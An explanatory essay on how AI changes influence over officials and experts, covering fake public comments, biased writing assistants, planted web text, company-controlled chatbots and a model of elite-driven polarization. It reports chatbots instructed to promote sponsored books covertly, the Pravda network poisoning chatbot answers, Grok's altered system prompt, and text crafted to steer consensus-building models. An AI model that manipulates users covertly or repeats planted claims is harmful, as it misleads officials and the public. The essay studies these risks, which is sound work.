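arXiv is a free website where scientists post papers before journals review them. On 1 October 2026 it limited every author to two submissions a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two.

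arXiv's moderators are volunteers, and their time did not double. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors were sending in many poor papers, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result, as Gault (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media.

The strain on moderators is documented. It is conjecture that AI-written papers have misled any official, but they plausibly could. When a paper took months to write, a large literature on a subject meant that many experts had thought it worth their time. A minister's adviser can infer much less from the number of papers today. Some of the growth is real research that AI has made faster, and Avasthi (2026) criticizes the limit for making the pace of science depend on how much spare time volunteers have.

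The flood of papers may also make it harder for outsiders to post their work. In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers, both of which suit an idea campaign, unless they had already passed peer review. Since January 2026, it has also required new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, whereas an academic email address used to be enough. Price (2026) reports in *Repositories* that SocArXiv, a similar site for social science, turned away papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. If people with connections find such rules easier to satisfy, making papers easier to write could protect the existing elite consensus.

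There is less evidence about briefs and model laws. In 2025 Deloitte, a consultancy, had to refund part of its fee for a $440,000 report to the Australian government after AI tools put invented references into it (Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*). AI could draft a separate version of a model law for each American state in an afternoon, but writing the text was never the hardest part of spreading a model law. Harry Laughlin's model sterilisation law spread because legislators wanted such a law and the Supreme Court had upheld Virginia's version.

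AI may also make experts' writing more alike. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that AI models changed both the argument and the style of the essays they edited, and that different models moved the essays in the same direction. If experts at ten institutions draft with similar tools, their agreement will be weaker evidence than it looks, as the eugenicists' agreement was.

### Letters to legislators and agencies

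People were sending fake letters before chatbots existed. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million public comments on its internet rules. One organised campaign produced more than 8 million of them, and a single student on the other side produced 7 million. The fraud was easy to spot because only 6 per cent of the comments were unique, but a modern chatbot can make every letter different.

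In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner describe an experiment they ran in 2020. Students wrote letters for and against policies on six issues, and GPT-3, an early language model, produced more letters in the same style. Kreps and Kriner then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators and counted the replies. Legislators answered the AI's emails only 2 percentage points less often than the students'. The reply rates were nearly identical on guns and health care, but about 4 points lower for the AI's emails on policing, abortion and taxes.

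A reply shows that an office believed a letter was real, but not that the letter changed anyone's mind. The students who wrote the human letters were not real constituents, so the experiment did not compare AI letters with genuine ones. Some legislators said they had spotted fakes because the letters mentioned nothing local or contained slips, such as a "Rebecca Johnson" who was a single father. Current models would make fewer such mistakes.

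The best-known real case is in California, where the air quality agency for the Los Angeles region voted 7 to 5 in June 2025 against charging fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency usually receives fewer than half a dozen comments on an agenda item, but more than 20,000 comments opposing the fees had arrived through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. Staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Five answered, and three of them knew nothing about the message.

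The *Los Angeles Times* investigation, which appears in Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, says insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. Nobody outside CiviClick knows how much of the writing AI did, and five replies are too few to estimate how many comments were fake. CiviClick's chief executive says the company contacted more than half a million people, so many of the senders may have been real. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge them in court. The consultant who ran the campaign took credit for its effect, but claiming influence helps consultants attract clients.

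The larger effect may be on genuine letters. If officials assume that AI wrote a pile of letters, they will ignore sincere writers too. Kreps and Kriner expect legislators to rely more on polls and town meetings. Some will probably also rely more on people they already know, which would help an insider strategy and weaken a public one.

### Officials who write with AI

Officials use these tools themselves. In 2023 Ted Lieu, the Democratic congressman who later sponsored the "kill switch" bill, published an article in favour of regulating AI, and ChatGPT wrote its first paragraph (The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*). Lieu had told ChatGPT which side to take, so it supplied only the wording. An aide who starts typing a memo before forming a view may be easier to influence.

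In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of these people a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues later ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in all, for *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). An AI assistant suggested biased sentence completions as participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Participants' attitudes moved towards the positions the suggestions favoured by about half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed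 Study Finds*. That is roughly 12 points on a 100-point scale, similar to the immediate effect of a whole conversation with a persuasive chatbot. Scientific American reports that opinions shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warnings about it made little difference.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Its participants accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw. Someone who reads five good points for one side and none for the other can end up with a lopsided view without accepting a bad argument.

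These experiments used ordinary people and measured their attitudes soon after they wrote. A tax official with twenty years' experience would probably change their views on tax less. The researchers also biased the assistants on purpose, and there is no good public evidence that anyone has done this to a tool officials use.

### Automated accounts and planted text

Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested AI against champion debaters, cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public. They also cite evidence that AI writes a growing share of social media posts. It is much less clear whether these posts persuade many people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that AI had little influence on recent national elections compared with politicians' willingness to lie, because people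 are hard to reach and persuade with any tool.

Journalists and political staff are easier to reach because many read social media to learn what people think. Automated accounts could influence them by making an opinion look common, without persuading anyone that it is right. In Kuran's model, people speak up once they believe enough others agree, so a few thousand convincing fake accounts might set off a real change in what people say. The fake accounts might equally make everyone distrust apparent majorities. Neither effect has been shown among elites.

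A campaign can also try to influence officials by publishing material for AI models to learn from or find when they search the web. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites with few human readers, published several million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time when asked about them. Later that year, academic researchers tested a different set of questions and put the figure at about 5 per cent, mostly on obscure subjects where the chatbots could find little else. Planted text can therefore reach users, but how often depends heavily on the question. A new technical issue in AI policy that few people have written about would be a good target.

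Some people get their words into a model this way without meaning to. AI safety advocates have argued on public forums for more than twenty years, and AI companies have probably trained their models on much of that writing. Nobody knows how much it affects what chatbots tell officials about the danger of AI.

### The companies behind the chatbots

In a few minutes, a company can change what its chatbot tells millions of people. After Grok suddenly began making claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in May 2025, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions it receives before each conversation. The company did not name the person. It promised stricter reviews of such changes and began publishing the instructions. Elon Musk, who was born in South Africa, had often made similar claims.

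The episode shows how few people it takes to change a chatbot's message, though not whether the message persuaded anyone. A subtler change might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well people notice such persuasion. They secretly marked a fifth of the e-books on offer as sponsored, then had 2,012 regular readers choose one to keep. A reader choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time.

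| How readers found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4 per cent | 2.9 per cent |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8 per cent | 3.6 per cent |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2 per cent | 17.9 per cent |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 per cent | 35.1 per cent |
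| Chatbot with instructions to promote them without being noticed | 40.7 per cent | 9.5 per cent |

The detection score is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that really were promoted, with readers who noticed no bias counted as zero. Hiding the promotion made it less effective but roughly halved the detection score. A company would find political views harder to shift, because most people care more about abortion or taxes than about which free novel they get. But legislators have no firm opinion on many of the questions that come before them.

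People outside the company can try to steer an AI system as well. Some researchers want to use AI to combine many citizens' opinions into a statement that most of them would accept. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from a British public deliberation experiment to test whether a participant could push such a statement towards one side with text written to influence the model rather than to express an opinion. A participant could, but how well this worked depended on how divided the participants were and on the style of the text. The thesis also develops defences that make the systems harder to steer. A government that adopted one of these systems would need such defences, because officials might mistake a manipulated statement for the public's considered view.

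### Why an elite might want a divided public

Idea campaigns try to persuade elites, but AI also makes it easier for elites to persuade everyone else. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) uses a mathematical model to work out which opinions a ruling elite would want the public to hold once persuasion becomes easier.

In each period of the model, the elite prefers one of two policies, and its preference can change with events. The elite can adopt a policy only if at least half the public supports it. It can pay to move public opinion, but each extra point costs more than the last. Opinion then stays where it is until the elite pays to move it again.

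Suppose 80 per cent of people support policy A, which the elite also wants this year. There is an even chance that the elite will want policy B instead next year. Getting its way is worth 10 units each year, and moving opinion by *x* points costs *x*² ÷ 100 units. If the elite does nothing now and wants B next year, it will have to lower support for A by 30 points, to 50 per cent, at a cost of 9. The chance of this is even, so the expected cost is 4.5. If the elite lowers support to 70 per cent now, that costs 1 immediately, with an even chance of a further cost of 4 next year, so the expected total is 3. The elite therefore does better by weakening support for a policy it currently favours.

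If support for A is 90 per cent, the minimum expected cost of preparing for a change of policy is about 5.3, while the expected gain is only 5, so the elite leaves opinion alone. But if AI halves the cost of persuasion, the expected cost falls to about 2.7, and the elite lowers support to about 77 per cent. Over many periods, opinion moves towards an even split, where the elite can get either policy at almost no cost. Kunievsky uses "polarization" to mean only this kind of split, whether or not the two halves of the public hate each other.

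The result can reverse when two opposed elites take turns in power, because the rival can move an evenly split public just as easily. With the original costs, a rival would pay to move opinion by up to about 32 points, so the elite in power may try to raise support for its policy to 82 per cent, just beyond what the rival would pay to overturn. If costs halve, it needs about 95 per cent to be safe, so cheaper persuasion could produce more agreement. If costs fall to a quarter of their original level, the rival can afford to overturn even unanimous support. In Kunievsky's simulations of long contests, opinion again moves towards an even split once persuasion is that cheap.

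Kunievsky acknowledges that the model ignores the harm caused by division, such as political violence and a weaker ability to solve common problems. The model also leaves out journalists and campaigners, and its public never argues back. It assumes that opinion stays put once changed, which is doubtful because most of AI's effect on opinions in the debating study had faded within ten months. An elite that had to repeat its persuasion to keep the public divided would have less reason to divide it.

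The model also describes most idea campaigns poorly. In the model, the elite wants a divided public as insurance in case its own aims change. The Fabians and Hayek's economists wanted much the same things for decades, so they had good reason to seek broad agreement. The model better fits a government or company whose interests change from year to year, but there is no evidence yet that one has used AI to divide the public for this reason.

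### Cheaper help for poor groups

The AI tools that make fraud easier also help people who could never afford a lobbyist. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which handles complaints about banks and lenders, had recorded a fivefold rise in complaints by September 2026. Chen attributes the rise to ordinary people using AI to file complaints rather than to bad actors. Many of the complaints may come from people who previously gave up on the form. Kreps and Kriner (2023), in *How AI Threatens Democracy*, warn about fake letters but accept that chatbots can help citizens deal with a bureaucracy or write to an official. AI can also help legislators reply. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* describes experiments in which personalised replies written with AI's help increased constituents' trust.

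Sidney and Beatrice Webb spent years collecting the statistics that gave the Fabians their authority. With AI, a volunteer group can now gather and summarise public figures on a subject in days, although someone still has to check them. Rich groups save time too, but they could already afford researchers, so the change should matter more to groups that could not. AI does little to help any group get a meeting with a minister.

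AI can also make elites' beliefs more accurate. In several experiments, chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories, including among people who distrust AI. An assistant that can follow citations could tell a judge that five authorities on a question all rely on the same survey, which would have been useful in the 1920s. AI could also give officials more accurate information about the public. In a study of Brazilian voters, Gudiño-Rosero and two colleagues found that AI models could predict a person's views on particular policies better than assuming that everyone agrees with their side's candidate. Adding these predictions to a random sample of voters gave a better estimate of what the whole group wanted. Officials with such estimates would be less likely to mistake 20,000 emails for public opinion.

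AI can make officials better or worse informed, depending partly on what they ask it to do. Asking a chatbot to find the weakest claim in a brief is useful regardless of who wrote the brief. If officials ask it to defend the brief instead, it will usually produce an argument even when the brief is weak.

### The debate about AI itself

AI safety advocates could gain a lot from using AI to write, because many of their grassroots groups have almost no staff. But misusing it could do them a lot of harm. Opponents already accuse them of passing off donors' views as public opinion, and one batch of invented letters would make that accusation much more credible. AI could also make their research harder to evaluate. Much of it appears on forums without peer review, where readers judge a post partly by the effort behind it, which AI makes easy to fake.

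The advocates' opponents need cheap text less, since Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC, could always pay writers. It might benefit more from chatbots that talk to voters individually, which no campaign could previously afford on a large scale. Committees that favour regulation could use such chatbots too.

AI companies are parties to the dispute and also run one of the channels through which people learn about it. When a congressional aide asks a chatbot whether a bill on AI testing is sensible, the answer comes from a product of a company that the bill would regulate. No public evidence shows that a company has told its chatbot to argue for or against such a bill. Even so, each company has to decide how its chatbot should describe the danger of AI, and any decision will favour someone.

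Outsiders can check for some kinds of bias by asking several companies' chatbots the same questions and comparing the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken different positions on some bills, so a bias towards either company's position might stand out. A bias that suited the whole industry would be much harder to find, because every chatbot might share it.
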